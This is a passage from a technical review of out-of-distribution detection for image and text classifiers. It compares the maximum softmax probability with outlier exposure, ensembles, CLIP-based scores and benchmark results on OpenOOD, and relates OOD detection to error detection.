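The last experiment concerned text. BART, a language model, had learned from the Multi-NLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It labelled 96.3 percent of ID test pairs correctly. The first OOD dataset was SNLI, whose sentences describe images, and the MSP accepted 95.6 percent of its pairs, no better than chance. The second was QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, and the MSP accepted 82.6 percent. (The text of the paper puts the QNLI figure above 92 percent for all the scores,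 but its table gives 83 to 88 percent.)

SNLI is weak evidence for the argument because it uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI. A model that confidently labels a pair of image captions "contradiction" may be right, and Li and colleagues say that users often want a model to handle such inputs instead of flagging them. BART's accuracy on SNLI would help to show whether its confidence is justified, but they do not report it. QNLI is a better test because its task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and a question cannot follow logically from another sentence.

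### How much the MSP can still detect

The argument shows that the MSP is not guaranteed to rank inputs well, but label uncertainty can still be a useful stand-in for membership of the distribution if unfamiliar inputs usually lack the features that make a classifier confident. The benchmarks show that this is often so. On the current version of the OpenOOD benchmark, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, found that the MSP's average AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 88.0 on near-OOD data and 90.7 on far-OOD data. For a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the averages were 83.3 and 90.1.

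Li and colleagues call the use of supervised classifiers for OOD detection "a wholly misspecified enterprise", which goes further than their evidence. A misspecified score can still be good enough for some purposes, but anyone relying on it needs evidence that it works on the kind of OOD inputs they expect, because the reasoning behind the score does not establish this. Measuring label uncertainty makes sense for a user who mainly wants to catch the classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs.

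### Larger pre-trained models

One reply is that more varied pre-training will give networks features that separate ID from OOD inputs, even if the classifier does not need them. Li and colleagues agree that pre-training helps. Across 54 networks, they found that the AUROC of the MSP rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75 percent. Above that, the pre-training data mattered more.

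They doubt that scale will solve the problem. They repeated their test with a linear classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD images, using twelve networks of increasing size. Even with the largest, a DINOv2 network pre-trained on 142 million images, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points short of 100. The best of six practical detectors did worse than the linear classifier on every network, and the gap stayed large as the networks grew.

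Rozumnyi and colleagues have since tested newer networks. With the best of 21 detectors, EVA02-L reached an AUROC of 96.2 on ImageNet-OOD. But EVA02-L was partly trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD photos, so these classes were not really new to it and the result may not answer the objection. Li and colleagues had noticed a similar jump in their own results for networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. On the 655 mislabelled ImageNet photos that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected, the best AUROC for EVA02-L was 84.2, and its best detector accepted 65.0 percent of the photos. DINOv3-7B, a network with 6.7 billion parameters, accepted 64.4 percent.

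Another of their experiments tested vision-language models, which compare a photo with written class names, so a user can add names for things outside the known classes. Using only the ImageNet class names, eight such models accepted an average of 77.8 percent of the OOD photos with their best detectors. Adding names suggested by a language model, mostly close relatives of the known classes, reduced this to 58.6 percent. Adding the correct names of the OOD classes reduced it to 13.8 percent. This suggests that the features already contained most of the necessary information, but that using it required knowing which unfamiliar things to expect, which corresponds to p_OOD in the density ratio.

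*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) independently found a similar pattern while auditing a different kind of detector. The study measured how a network's features change when parts of it are switched off. Across 19 settings with seven datasets, a linear classifier with access to labelled OOD inputs separated them from ID inputs with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00. Detectors fitted only on ID data never matched the classifier's performance.

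Balachandran also warns against treating every failure as irreducible. On a set of scanned documents, one detector had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, had been in the training data, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After retraining without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

Another response is to measure epistemic uncertainty, for example by how much the separately trained networks in an ensemble disagree. A Bayesian method instead keeps a probability distribution over a network's weights.

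Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty still concerns only the known classes. They also consider what happens as the amount of ID data grows without limit. The data eventually determine the weights, so the disagreement disappears. If epistemic uncertainty were the right measure, no input could then be OOD. But an airplane is still neither a cat nor a dog, however many pictures of pets the model is trained on. The density ratio, by contrast, does not depend on the size of the training set.

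To demonstrate this, they took the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a Bayesian classification layer for the classes airplane, dog and truck. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse and approached the performance of an ordinary layer with fixed weights.

The experiment is a favourable case for their argument because a single linear layer has few weights, and enough data can determine all of them. In a deep network, many settings of the weights may fit the ID data equally well and still give different predictions for an airplane, however many pets the training set contains, so disagreement need not vanish in practice. Disagreement may also be missing where it would be useful, because the networks in an ensemble learn from the same data and may all pick up the same misleading feature.

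### An extra class for everything else

Training an extra class on outliers, usually from another dataset, changes what the classifier learns, so this reply addresses the objection more directly. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that with enough data and an ideal classifier, one minus the probability of the extra class equals P(ID | x), which ranks inputs in the same order as the density ratio.

The ratio in this result is between the ID data and the *training* outliers, so it is the best score for new OOD inputs only if they come from the same distribution as those outliers. This explains why the network trained with cups and skyscrapers as "other" did well on bottles but not on hamsters. Li and colleagues consider the extra class the most natural fix, but only where someone can collect outliers that represent the inputs the classifier will receive.

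### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure also uses training outliers but keeps the original classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained a classifier to be correct on ID inputs and undecided on outliers. With K classes, the loss is

average of −log p(y | x) over ID inputs x with label y
+ λ × average of −(1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x′) over outliers x′

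The first part is the usual training loss. The second is smallest when the model gives every class a probability of 1/K. Its weight, λ, was 0.5 for images. Unlike adding a class, this method still uses the MSP as the detection score.

For classifiers of small photos, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection from the web, after removal of the images that also appear in CIFAR. For Tiny ImageNet and Places365, they came from about 22,000 ImageNet classes, without the images in ImageNet-1K. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the test OOD datasets separate from the training outliers. The average AUROCs, in percent, improved by a wide margin:

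| ID data | MSP | MSP after outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| film reviews | 61.6 | 89.3 |

The benefit can extend to quite different inputs. A classifier of house numbers exposed to ordinary photos also became better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs. When Hendrycks and colleagues used artificial outliers, made by distorting images with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of OOD input no better than before.

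More recent results are mixed. Wan and colleagues compared the ordinary MSP with outlier exposure and with an extra class, using ResNet-18 networks and the OpenOOD tests. The table gives average AUROCs in percent.

| ID data | OOD data | MSP | Outlier exposure | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7 | 96.0 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
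| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8 | 81.4 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | near | 83.3 | 84.5 | 84.2 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | far | 90.1 | 88.2 | 89.8 |

On CIFAR, both methods helped most with near-OOD data. One of the near-OOD test sets was Tiny ImageNet, and the training outliers were also shrunken ImageNet photos, though of other classes. On the ImageNet subset, using the remaining 800 ImageNet classes as outliers barely helped with near-OOD data and made detection of far-OOD data worse.

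Even ideal outlier exposure leaves label uncertainty in the score. Let q be the probability that an input is ID rather than a training outlier, and m the highest class probability it would have if it were ID. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the MSP of an ideal network is then

MSP = q × m + (1 − q)/K

With ten classes, an ambiguous digit with q = 0.99 and m = 0.55 gets a score of 0.55. A suspicious input with q = 0.6 and m = 0.99 gets 0.63 and ranks higher, although it is far more likely to be an outlier. Scoring by one minus the probability of an extra class would rank the digit higher. The difference seems small in practice, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the methods performed similarly when trained in the same way.

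The formula also shows how outlier exposure could affect the classifier with an AUROC of 0.4. If it had ten classes and the training outliers resembled its OOD inputs, q would be near zero for those inputs, so their scores would fall from 0.95 to about 0.1 and the AUROC would rise to 1. If the training outliers were very different from the OOD inputs, q could stay near one and the scores near 0.95.

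Outlier exposure also lowers accuracy. Wan and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary ID images fell by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. Li and colleagues found a much larger drop on images that had changed in style or quality but still belonged to the known classes. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with shrunken ImageNet photos as outliers, then tested it on similar photos from other collections and on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was more than 10 percent lower than with ordinary training. Detection improved on most of their OOD datasets, but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look nothing like the photos used as outliers.

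## How results vary with the test data and the classifier

The AUROC depends on the classifier, the ID inputs and the OOD inputs, and changing any of them can shift it by several points or more. Using the MSP, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 separates CIFAR-10 test images from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 87.2. If the two datasets swap roles, the AUROC drops to 78.5. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists both figures in a comparison of detectors on the OpenOOD benchmark.

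### One classifier, five OOD datasets

For ImageNet-1K, the comparison uses a single classifier, a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer network) that OpenOOD distributes already trained. The results for the MSP and other existing scores date from 2023, when OpenOOD's developers published them with version 1.5 of the benchmark. They therefore describe a standard reference network, not the best classifier available in 2026. The AUROCs are in percent:

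| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | Textures | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.09 | 79.95 | 82.43 | 84.86 | 88.41 |
| MSP with temperature scaling | 72.87 | 81.41 | 84.95 | 87.22 | 90.50 |
| Maximum logit | 72.51 | 80.41 | 88.39 | 89.17 | 91.17 |
| Energy score | 72.08 | 79.70 | 88.70 | 89.06 | 90.63 |
| ReAct | 73.03 | 81.73 | 92.79 | 91.87 | 96.34 |
| ViM | 65.54 | 78.63 | 97.97 | 90.50 | 89.56 |

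SSB-hard contains classes from ImageNet-21K that resemble the 1,000 known classes, and NINCO is a hand-checked set of difficult images. In the OpenOOD benchmark, these two are near-OOD and the other three datasets are far-OOD. ReAct caps unusually large features before the network computes its logits. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions in which ID features vary.

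The MSP's AUROC varies by 16 points across the OOD test sets, although the network and the ID images stay the same. The best of the five alternatives beats the MSP by 0.9 and 1.8 points on the near-OOD sets, and by 7 to 16 points on the far-OOD sets. The energy score's AUROC is no higher than the MSP's on either near-OOD set, and its FPR95 is worse (76.5 against 74.5 percent on SSB-hard, and 60.6 against 56.9 percent on NINCO).

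ViM averages 84.4 over the five sets and the MSP averages 81.6, so someone who reads only the averages would choose ViM, even if they expect inputs like those in SSB-hard, where ViM is more than six points worse than the MSP.

Newer detectors do little better than the MSP on SSB-hard. Park and colleagues' detector, FOLD, reaches an AUROC of 73.95 there with its one setting tuned on a few OOD images. When they tuned it on ID data alone, the AUROC was 71.74, slightly below the MSP's. The best version of FOLD averages 87.9 over four ID datasets and all their OOD sets, compared with 84.4 for the MSP.

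The AUROCs on ImageNet's near-OOD sets are low partly because OpenOOD sorted the OOD sets into near and far by how hard they are to detect. ImageNet's classes are so varied that sorting the sets by content would have been difficult. For CIFAR, OpenOOD did sort them by content, and the division is a poor guide to difficulty. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, the MSP gets an AUROC of 82.1 on Tiny ImageNet, which is near-OOD, but only 76.1 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which are far-OOD. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST is the easiest of the six OOD sets, at 92.6.

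Some alternatives to the MSP change the network instead of the score. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many ways of estimating uncertainty with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On far-OOD data, ensembles and several other methods clearly beat a single ordinary network. Evidential networks, which are trained to predict a distribution over class probabilities, were among the worst, so a more elaborate representation of uncertainty does not guarantee a better ranking.

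### ID objects among the OOD images

Some OOD test sets contain images that are not OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, who introduced NINCO in *In or Out?*, inspected the sets commonly paired with ImageNet. In some, more than half of the images showed an object from one of the 1,000 known classes.

The damage is easy to estimate. Suppose a share c of the supposed OOD images show ID objects and score like ordinary ID images, and let A be the AUROC on the rest. Then

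measured AUROC = (1 − c) × A + c × 0.5

because an ID image outscores another ID image half of the time. If a fifth of the images are contaminated, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 gets 0.82. If half are, a perfect detector of unfamiliar objects gets only 0.75.

A worse detector can then score higher than a better one. If the OOD set consists of scene photos in a recognisable style, a detector that responds to the style will also reject the contaminated images, and this will raise its AUROC. It could score close to 1 on a set where the perfect detector of unfamiliar objects scores 0.75.

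For NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked each of 5,879 images in 64 classes to make sure it contained no ImageNet-1K object. The opposite error, OOD images in the ID set, matters less here. The 655 mislabelled photos that Rozumnyi and colleagues found make up 1.3 percent of ImageNet's validation images, and by the same reasoning they would lower a perfect detector's AUROC by about 0.7 points.

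### New classes or a new style

Even a clean OOD set may differ from the ID data in more than its classes. Textures consists of close-ups of surfaces, while most ImageNet photos show whole objects. SSB-hard comes from the same larger collection as ImageNet-1K, so its photos are similar in kind to the ID photos. ViM's AUROC is 98 on Textures and 66 on SSB-hard, which would make sense if ViM mostly detects unusual kinds of picture. But the two sets also differ in how closely their contents resemble the known classes, so this comparison alone cannot show whether that is the reason.

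William Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky introduced the ImageNet-OOD dataset in a 2023 paper of the same name to separate semantic shift from covariate shift. They chose classes from ImageNet-21K and removed those that overlap with the 1,000 known classes or might be confused with them by definition, which left as little covariate shift as they could manage. They found that recent detectors responded more to covariate shift than to semantic shift, and improved little on the MSP for new classes. The results on SSB-hard agree, but the two datasets are not fully independent evidence because both draw on ImageNet-21K.

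A detector that responds to style is useful when users also want to reject inputs with covariate shift. However, a high AUROC on Textures is weak evidence that the detector would flag a new species of shark.

### What OpenOOD fixes

Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, warn that a test on a single pair of datasets, such as CIFAR-10 against SVHN, can give a biased estimate of real-world performance. OpenOOD reduces this problem by using several OOD sets and the same rules for every detector. As Park and colleagues describe the rules:

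- For CIFAR, the benchmark drops 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlap with the ID data, and another 1,305 far-OOD images whose content matches a known class.
- For ImageNet, 45,000 of the 50,000 validation images serve as ID test data. The other 5,000 are for tuning.
- Detectors with adjustable settings may also use a small OOD validation set, whose categories do not appear in the OOD test sets. It consists of 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images for CIFAR and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O for ImageNet.
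- Results for CIFAR and for the 200-class version of ImageNet are averages over three training runs. For ImageNet-1K there is only the one ResNet-50.

The benchmark still has two weaknesses. The OOD images for tuning come from the same collections as some of the test images, so a detector with many settings, unlike the MSP, could adapt to the look of a collection even though the tuning and test categories differ. The benchmark also has only one network for ImageNet-1K, so readers can't tell how much the results would change if someone trained the same design again.

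Papers that follow OpenOOD can also report different averages under the same name. For example, Hofman and colleagues follow OpenOOD but average their far-OOD results over only iNaturalist and Textures, leaving out OpenImage-O.

### Other networks, same test

Park and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-1K test with four other network designs. The table gives the average AUROC over the OOD sets.

| Network | MSP | Energy score | ReAct |
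|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 79.80 | 82.51 | 83.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.55 | 84.03 | 87.15 |
| ResNeXt | 82.00 | 84.83 | 87.40 |
| Wide residual network | 83.19 | 84.43 | 85.69 |
| RegNet | 88.05 | 92.82 | 84.93 |

The MSP on RegNet does better than ReAct on ResNet-50, so changing the network can help as much as changing the score. ReAct's AUROC is more than five points higher than the MSP's on ResNet-50 but three points lower on RegNet. A ranking of detectors on OpenOOD's ResNet-50 is therefore a poor guide to which detector to use on a different network.

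The training data can also determine whether a change raises or lowers the AUROC. Dividing each feature vector by its length, so that only its direction matters, raised ReAct's AUROC from 89.3 to 92.1 with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. With the 200-class ImageNet, it lowered the AUROC from 88.1 to 62.3. The MSP's AUROC changed much less, rising by about two points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet. Park and colleagues think the length of the features carries useful detail when the classes are varied, and mostly adds overconfidence when they are simple.

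### The number of classes

The MSP tends to detect OOD inputs less well when the classifier has more classes. Huang and Li measured this in *MOS* (2021) by training on subsets of ImageNet-1K. The average FPR95 of the MSP rose from 17 percent with 50 classes to 77 percent with all 1,000.

In the OpenOOD results, the MSP's AUROC is higher for classifiers with fewer classes. It averages 89.8 for CIFAR-10 and 78.6 for CIFAR-100, although CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class, which would lower the AUROC by itself. The two versions of ImageNet make a better comparison because they share their OOD sets. On SSB-hard, the AUROC is 80.4 with 200 classes and 72.1 with 1,000. On iNaturalist, it is 92.8 with 200 classes and 88.4 with 1,000. The 200-class classifier is the smaller network, a ResNet-18, so its higher AUROC is not due to a larger network.

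One likely reason is that long lists of classes often include similar ones. If two of the classes are similar breeds of husky, the classifier may give each a probability of 0.5 for an ordinary photo of one. An input split evenly between husky and teapot would also have an MSP of 0.5, although that split is a much stronger sign that the input is out-of-distribution.

FOLD happens to treat these two cases differently. Park and colleagues define it by the curvature of the energy score, but if pₖ is the probability of class k and wₖ its weight vector, the formula works out as

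FOLD = ½ Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼ pₖ |wⱼ − wₖ|²

where a higher value means a more suspicious input. (They also shrink long feature vectors before computing the probabilities.) Doubt between two classes counts for more when their weight vectors are far apart. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the score is 0.04 if the weight vectors are 0.4 apart, as they might be for two huskies, and 0.49 if they are 1.4 apart.

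Park and colleagues also tested a version that ignores the weight vectors. The two versions performed equally well on CIFAR-10, where few classes are closely related. Using the weight vectors improved the result by 1.6 points on ImageNet-1K and by 2.3 points on the 200-class ImageNet. This supports the explanation, but the small gains suggest that uncertainty between related classes is only part of the problem.

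### Accuracy on the known classes

More classes also usually mean lower accuracy, which is itself linked to detection performance. Vaze, Han and colleagues reported in *Open-Set Recognition* (2022) that networks with higher accuracy on the known classes tended to be better at recognising held-out ones. When they trained ordinary classifiers longer and with more varied distortions of the images, the classifiers performed as well as methods designed for the task.

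A more accurate classifier has a higher AUROC partly because it misclassifies fewer ID inputs, and misclassified inputs lower the AUROC. In the ImageNet networks that Krumpl and colleagues tested, the AUROC was 23 points lower for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. With a gap of that size, ten more points of accuracy would raise the overall AUROC by 2.3 points even if the AUROC for each group stayed the same.

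Krumpl and colleagues found that OOD detection improved with accuracy only up to a point, then declined as more elaborate training methods pushed accuracy higher. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that the AUROC stopped following accuracy above 75 percent. The more accurate of two modern classifiers therefore may not be the better detector.

### The training loss and the random seed

Two networks with the same design, training data and accuracy can give different AUROCs. Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several losses, using five random seeds for each. A seed fixes the network's starting weights and the order of the training images. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the MSP's AUROC over the seeds.

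| Training loss | Against CIFAR-100 | Against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.06 ± 0.46 | 88.16 ± 3.19 |
| Focal loss | 86.14 ± 0.58 | 87.31 ± 3.95 |
| Brier loss | 86.56 ± 0.17 | 93.33 ± 0.48 |
| Generative cross-entropy | 86.98 ± 0.09 | 94.33 ± 1.32 |

Cross-entropy is the usual training loss. Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies well. The Brier loss adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and their targets, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Zhan and colleagues propose generative cross-entropy, which divides the probability of the correct class by the total probability the network gives that class across all images in the current training step. Raising a class's probability for every image at once therefore does not lower the loss.

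AUROC differs by less than a point across the four losses when the out-of-distribution data is CIFAR-100, but by seven points when it is SVHN. On SVHN, changing the random seed of a network trained with cross-entropy affects AUROC nearly as much as changing the loss. Zhan and colleagues report that only some of the cross-entropy networks confidently assigned SVHN's house numbers to a CIFAR-10 class.

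If the AUROCs are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation of 3.19 means that two cross-entropy networks that differ only in their seed will be 3.6 points apart on average. This is far more than the sampling error on test sets of this size. Researchers who train one network with an old method and one with a new method could report a three-point gain on SVHN with a tiny standard error, even if the new method has no effect.

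Five seeds are enough to show that the Brier loss beats cross-entropy on SVHN, since the difference of 5.2 points is more than three times its standard error. The Brier loss and generative cross-entropy are only one point apart there, which is too close to rank them with five seeds. The paper does not report how many training images these networks had. Many of its other experiments use only 2,000 or 5,000, so the variation between seeds may be smaller with a full training set.

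### Training on one narrow domain

CIFAR and ImageNet mix animals, vehicles and household objects, but many classifiers are used on only one kind of image. *Beyond the Class Subspace* tests this case with eight datasets, each from a single domain such as satellite images or photos of food. For each dataset, the researchers left out some classes and trained a classifier on the rest. They then tested the classifier on the left-out classes and on images from other domains, including handwritten digits, house numbers, scenes and chest X-rays.

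These are the results for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, alongside its accuracy on the known classes. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Accuracy | AUROC of MSP, left-out classes | AUROC of MSP, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 99.7 | 85.0 | 90.9 |
| Satellite images | 99.3 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| Clothing | 98.4 | 73.8 | 93.4 |
| Waste | 90.0 | 76.7 | 87.3 |
| Yoga poses | 84.8 | 72.9 | 86.5 |
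| Kidney tissue | 78.9 | 64.3 | 71.3 |
| Rocks | 66.5 | 64.4 | 65.9 |
| Food | 52.9 | 66.4 | 74.1 |

With DINOv2 instead of the ResNet-50, the range for other domains was even wider, from 54.6 for rocks to 96.7 for colon tissue. An AUROC of 54.6 means that the MSP could barely tell rocks from house numbers and X-rays. (A modified training method that the paper proposes moved this range to between 56.3 and 98.4.)

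The paper attributes the weak results to information that training discards. All the slides in a tissue dataset come from the same kind of microscope, so the general look of a slide doesn't help identify its class. In a simplified linear model, an input is x = y × a + s, where the label y is 1 or −1, a is the direction that separates the two classes, and s is everything unrelated to the label. Training with a penalty on large weights produces features that respond only to changes along a. An input from another domain may differ greatly from the training data, but if the difference is perpendicular to a, the features and the MSP stay the same.

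The results for the MSP fit this account only partly. The networks trained on rocks and waste kept much more varied features than the other six, presumably because images within each class differ so much. They should therefore detect images from other domains best, but the rock network was the worst of the eight and the waste network was in the middle. Accuracy predicts the results better. Across the eight networks, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.86 for both kinds of OOD data. The arithmetic effect of misclassified inputs explains only part of this relationship. With the 23-point gap from ImageNet, the difference in accuracy between the colon tissue and rock networks would account for about 8 points of AUROC, but the actual difference on other domains is 25 points.

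The features of the network trained on kidney tissue still contained information about the domain that the highest class probability did not capture. The Mahalanobis distance separated other domains with an AUROC of 99.2, while the MSP got 71.3 from the same features.

The MSP's AUROC also depends on which classes are left out. The researchers tried five different choices for each dataset, and for colon tissue the AUROC on the left-out classes had a standard deviation of more than 12 points. A single split of a small dataset is therefore a poor guide to how the classifier would handle the next new class.

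### Classifiers that compare images with class names

Some pre-trained models can classify images without any training on the classes used. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image network and a text network trained on 400 million captioned images. Each network turns its input into a vector, and training made the vectors of an image and its caption point in similar directions. To build a classifier, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a hammerhead shark". CLIP then computes the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and each text's vector. The softmax uses these cosines as logits and turns them into class probabilities.

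Cosines lie between −1 and 1, and for real images and captions they differ by much less than that, so the temperature has a large effect. CLIP's own temperature is about 0.01. Ming, Cai and colleagues instead recommended a temperature of 1 for OOD detection in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022). Take an ID image that resembles two related class names, and an OOD image that weakly resembles one:

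| Cosines with three class names | MSP at T = 0.01 | MSP at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ID image: 0.30, 0.29, 0.15 | 0.731 | 0.3508 |
| OOD image: 0.22, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.965 | 0.3423 |

At CLIP's own temperature, the OOD image ranks higher because the ID image's two best matches split the probability. T = 1 is a very high temperature for cosine similarities, so at that temperature the ranking follows the top similarity minus the average, and the ID image ranks higher.

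Ming and colleagues used ImageNet-1K's class names and reached an average AUROC of about 91 on four OOD datasets. One of these was Places, whose scenes often contain ImageNet objects, and none was a near-OOD set like SSB-hard. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight vision-language models, and all eight did poorly on OOD photos from ImageNet itself.

Editing a zero-shot classifier's list of class names changes which images are OOD without changing the model's weights. It also changes every image's score, because softmax assigns some of the probability to each added name.

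### Language models that choose an answer

A language model can also act as a classifier. For example, the prompt asks whether a film review is positive (A) or negative (B), and the model computes a probability for every word or symbol that could come next. The MSP is then the higher of the probabilities of "A" and "B", taken either as they are or after dividing both by their sum so that they add up to one.

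Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.20 for a real review. For a cooking recipe it gives them 0.03 and 0.01, and most of the remaining probability goes to words that might begin a remark about the recipe. Dividing each probability by the sum of the two gives both inputs an MSP of 0.75. Without the division, the scores are 0.60 and 0.03. The division removes the overall level of the probabilities, just as the softmax removes that of the logits, and here the low level for the recipe shows that neither answer fits.

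Without rescaling the answer letters' probabilities to sum to one, the probability of "A" also depends on the wording of the prompt and on how likely the model is to start its answer with "The". A model trained on enough multiple-choice questions may put nearly all its probability on the listed letters for any input, in which case the raw and rescaled scores hardly differ. Two studies that both report "the MSP of a language model" may thus have measured different things, and a reader needs to know which probabilities went into the score.

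### What counts as OOD after pre-training

For a network trained only on CIFAR-10, a photo of a porcupine is outside both the list of classes and the training data. For a pre-trained model, a class can be missing from the list but present in the training data. CLIP was almost certainly trained on captioned pictures of porcupines, so when a user gives it ten class names without "porcupine", the photo is OOD only in the sense that no name on the list is right. The same applies to a language model tested on public texts from older benchmarks, many of which were online long before it was trained.

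The two meanings need different tests. A test of whether the model recognises that none of its answers is right can include porcupines even if the model saw them in training, as long as the objects it meets in use will also resemble ones it has seen. But a benchmark whose images were in the pre-training data overstates how well the model handles something truly new. EVA02-L's result on ImageNet-OOD, whose source was in its training data, therefore measures whether the model recognises that none of its answers is right.

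*Beyond the Class Subspace* adds chest X-rays to the usual OOD sets as an example of data outside DINOv2's pre-training. It also includes a detector that uses DINOv2's features directly, with no further training of the network. This detector's average AUROC was 99.6 for images from other domains but only 62.3 for left-out classes from the same domain. On colon tissue it was 28.6, which means the detector usually rated the unfamiliar kinds of tissue as more typical than the familiar ones. Broad pre-training had given the model plenty of opportunity to learn to tell a tissue slide from a house number, but it was little help in detecting a kind of tissue missing from the known classes.

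If a company keeps its pre-training data secret, nobody outside it can check whether the data include a test set. Using images taken after the model's release rules out exact copies, but those images may still show something that appears thousands of times in the pre-training data.

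## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors

Many people who install an OOD detector mainly want to avoid acting on wrong labels. The AUROC for OOD detection ignores whether the labels are right and uses only where each input came from. For a classifier of cats, dogs and horses, there are four cases:

| | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| ID input | an ordinary photo of a cat, labelled "cat" | a cat curled up in shadow, labelled "dog" |
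| OOD input | a drawing of a dog, labelled "dog" | an airplane, labelled "cat" |

OOD detection tries to separate the rows of this table, and error detection tries to separate the columns.

### Where the two aims conflict

The OOD AUROC goes up if the cat in shadow scores above the airplane, even though the classifier mislabels both and the user would want to reject both. It also goes up if the drawing scores below the ordinary photos, even though the classifier labels the drawing correctly.

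Under semantic shift, no OOD input can have a right label, so rejecting one always prevents an error. Detecting OOD inputs and detecting errors therefore conflict only over ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong, but these can change which detector scores better. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and compared the MSP with the energy score. With iNaturalist as the OOD data, the energy score was the better OOD detector. When they counted only correctly classified ID photos, however, the AUROCs were almost equal, at 94.2 for the MSP and 94.1 for the energy score. The energy score's advantage came from the misclassified ID photos, which it ranked closer to the correctly classified ones. This made it worse at detecting errors, with an AUROC of 82.1 against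 90.4 for the MSP.

The energy score did better than the MSP on some other datasets. In separating OOD inputs from correctly classified photos, its average AUROC over nine OOD datasets was 92.1, compared with 91.0 for the MSP. Its largest gains were on random noise and images of tissue, but it scored almost four points lower than the MSP on the ImageNet classes closest to the known ones.

### Chow's rule

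The MSP has a theoretical justification for error detection that it lacks for OOD detection. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and rejecting an input costs c, which is less than 1. If the most likely class of an ID input has a true probability of p, choosing that class costs 1 − p on average. The user should therefore reject the input if

1 − p > c

With c = 0.2, for example, the user should accept inputs whose p is at least 0.8. This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper. It is optimal because it makes the choice with the lower expected loss for each input, so no other rule can have a lower average loss.

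The rule assumes that all wrong labels are equally bad. Suppose that calling a malignant tumour benign carries a loss of 10 and the opposite mistake a loss of 1. A scan with a 90 percent probability of being malignant has an expected loss of 0.1 if the classifier calls it malignant. A scan with a 90 percent probability of being benign has an expected loss of 0.9 if the classifier calls it malignant and 1 if it calls it benign. The highest probability is the same for both scans, so the classifier can't use it alone to decide which to reject.

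With equal costs, the MSP is the classifier's own estimate of p. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, prove that the MSP is the best possible score for separating right predictions from wrong ones if it equals the probability of being right for every input. By Bayes' theorem,

density of x among right predictions / density of x among wrong predictions = constant × MSP / (1 − MSP)

The right side increases with the MSP, so ranking by the MSP is the same as ranking by this ratio, which is optimal by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. An overconfident classifier can still give the best ranking, as long as it is always more likely to be right on inputs with a higher MSP.

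The same argument does not work for unfamiliar classes. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which the known classes are always equally likely. Suppose a classifier knows cats and dogs but has never seen a fox. Of the animals that look like the one in photo A, 45 percent are cats, 45 percent are dogs and 10 percent are foxes. For photo B, the shares are 10, 10 and 80 percent. A perfect classifier of cats and dogs gives each class a probability of 0.5 for both photos, so no threshold on the MSP can reject B without also rejecting A.

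Heng and Soh also justify using the gap between the top two logits, provided the other classes have very little probability. This gap ranks inputs in the same order at any temperature, and it generally outperformed the MSP in their tests.

Scores based on features are less closely related to errors. Gogulapati measured how far each CIFAR-10 image lay from the centre of its predicted class in feature space, and this distance detected errors with an AUROC of 0.822, against 0.923 for the MSP. Adding the distance to the MSP and entropy lowered the AUROC to 0.881. The experiment used only one network, and more refined distances might do better.

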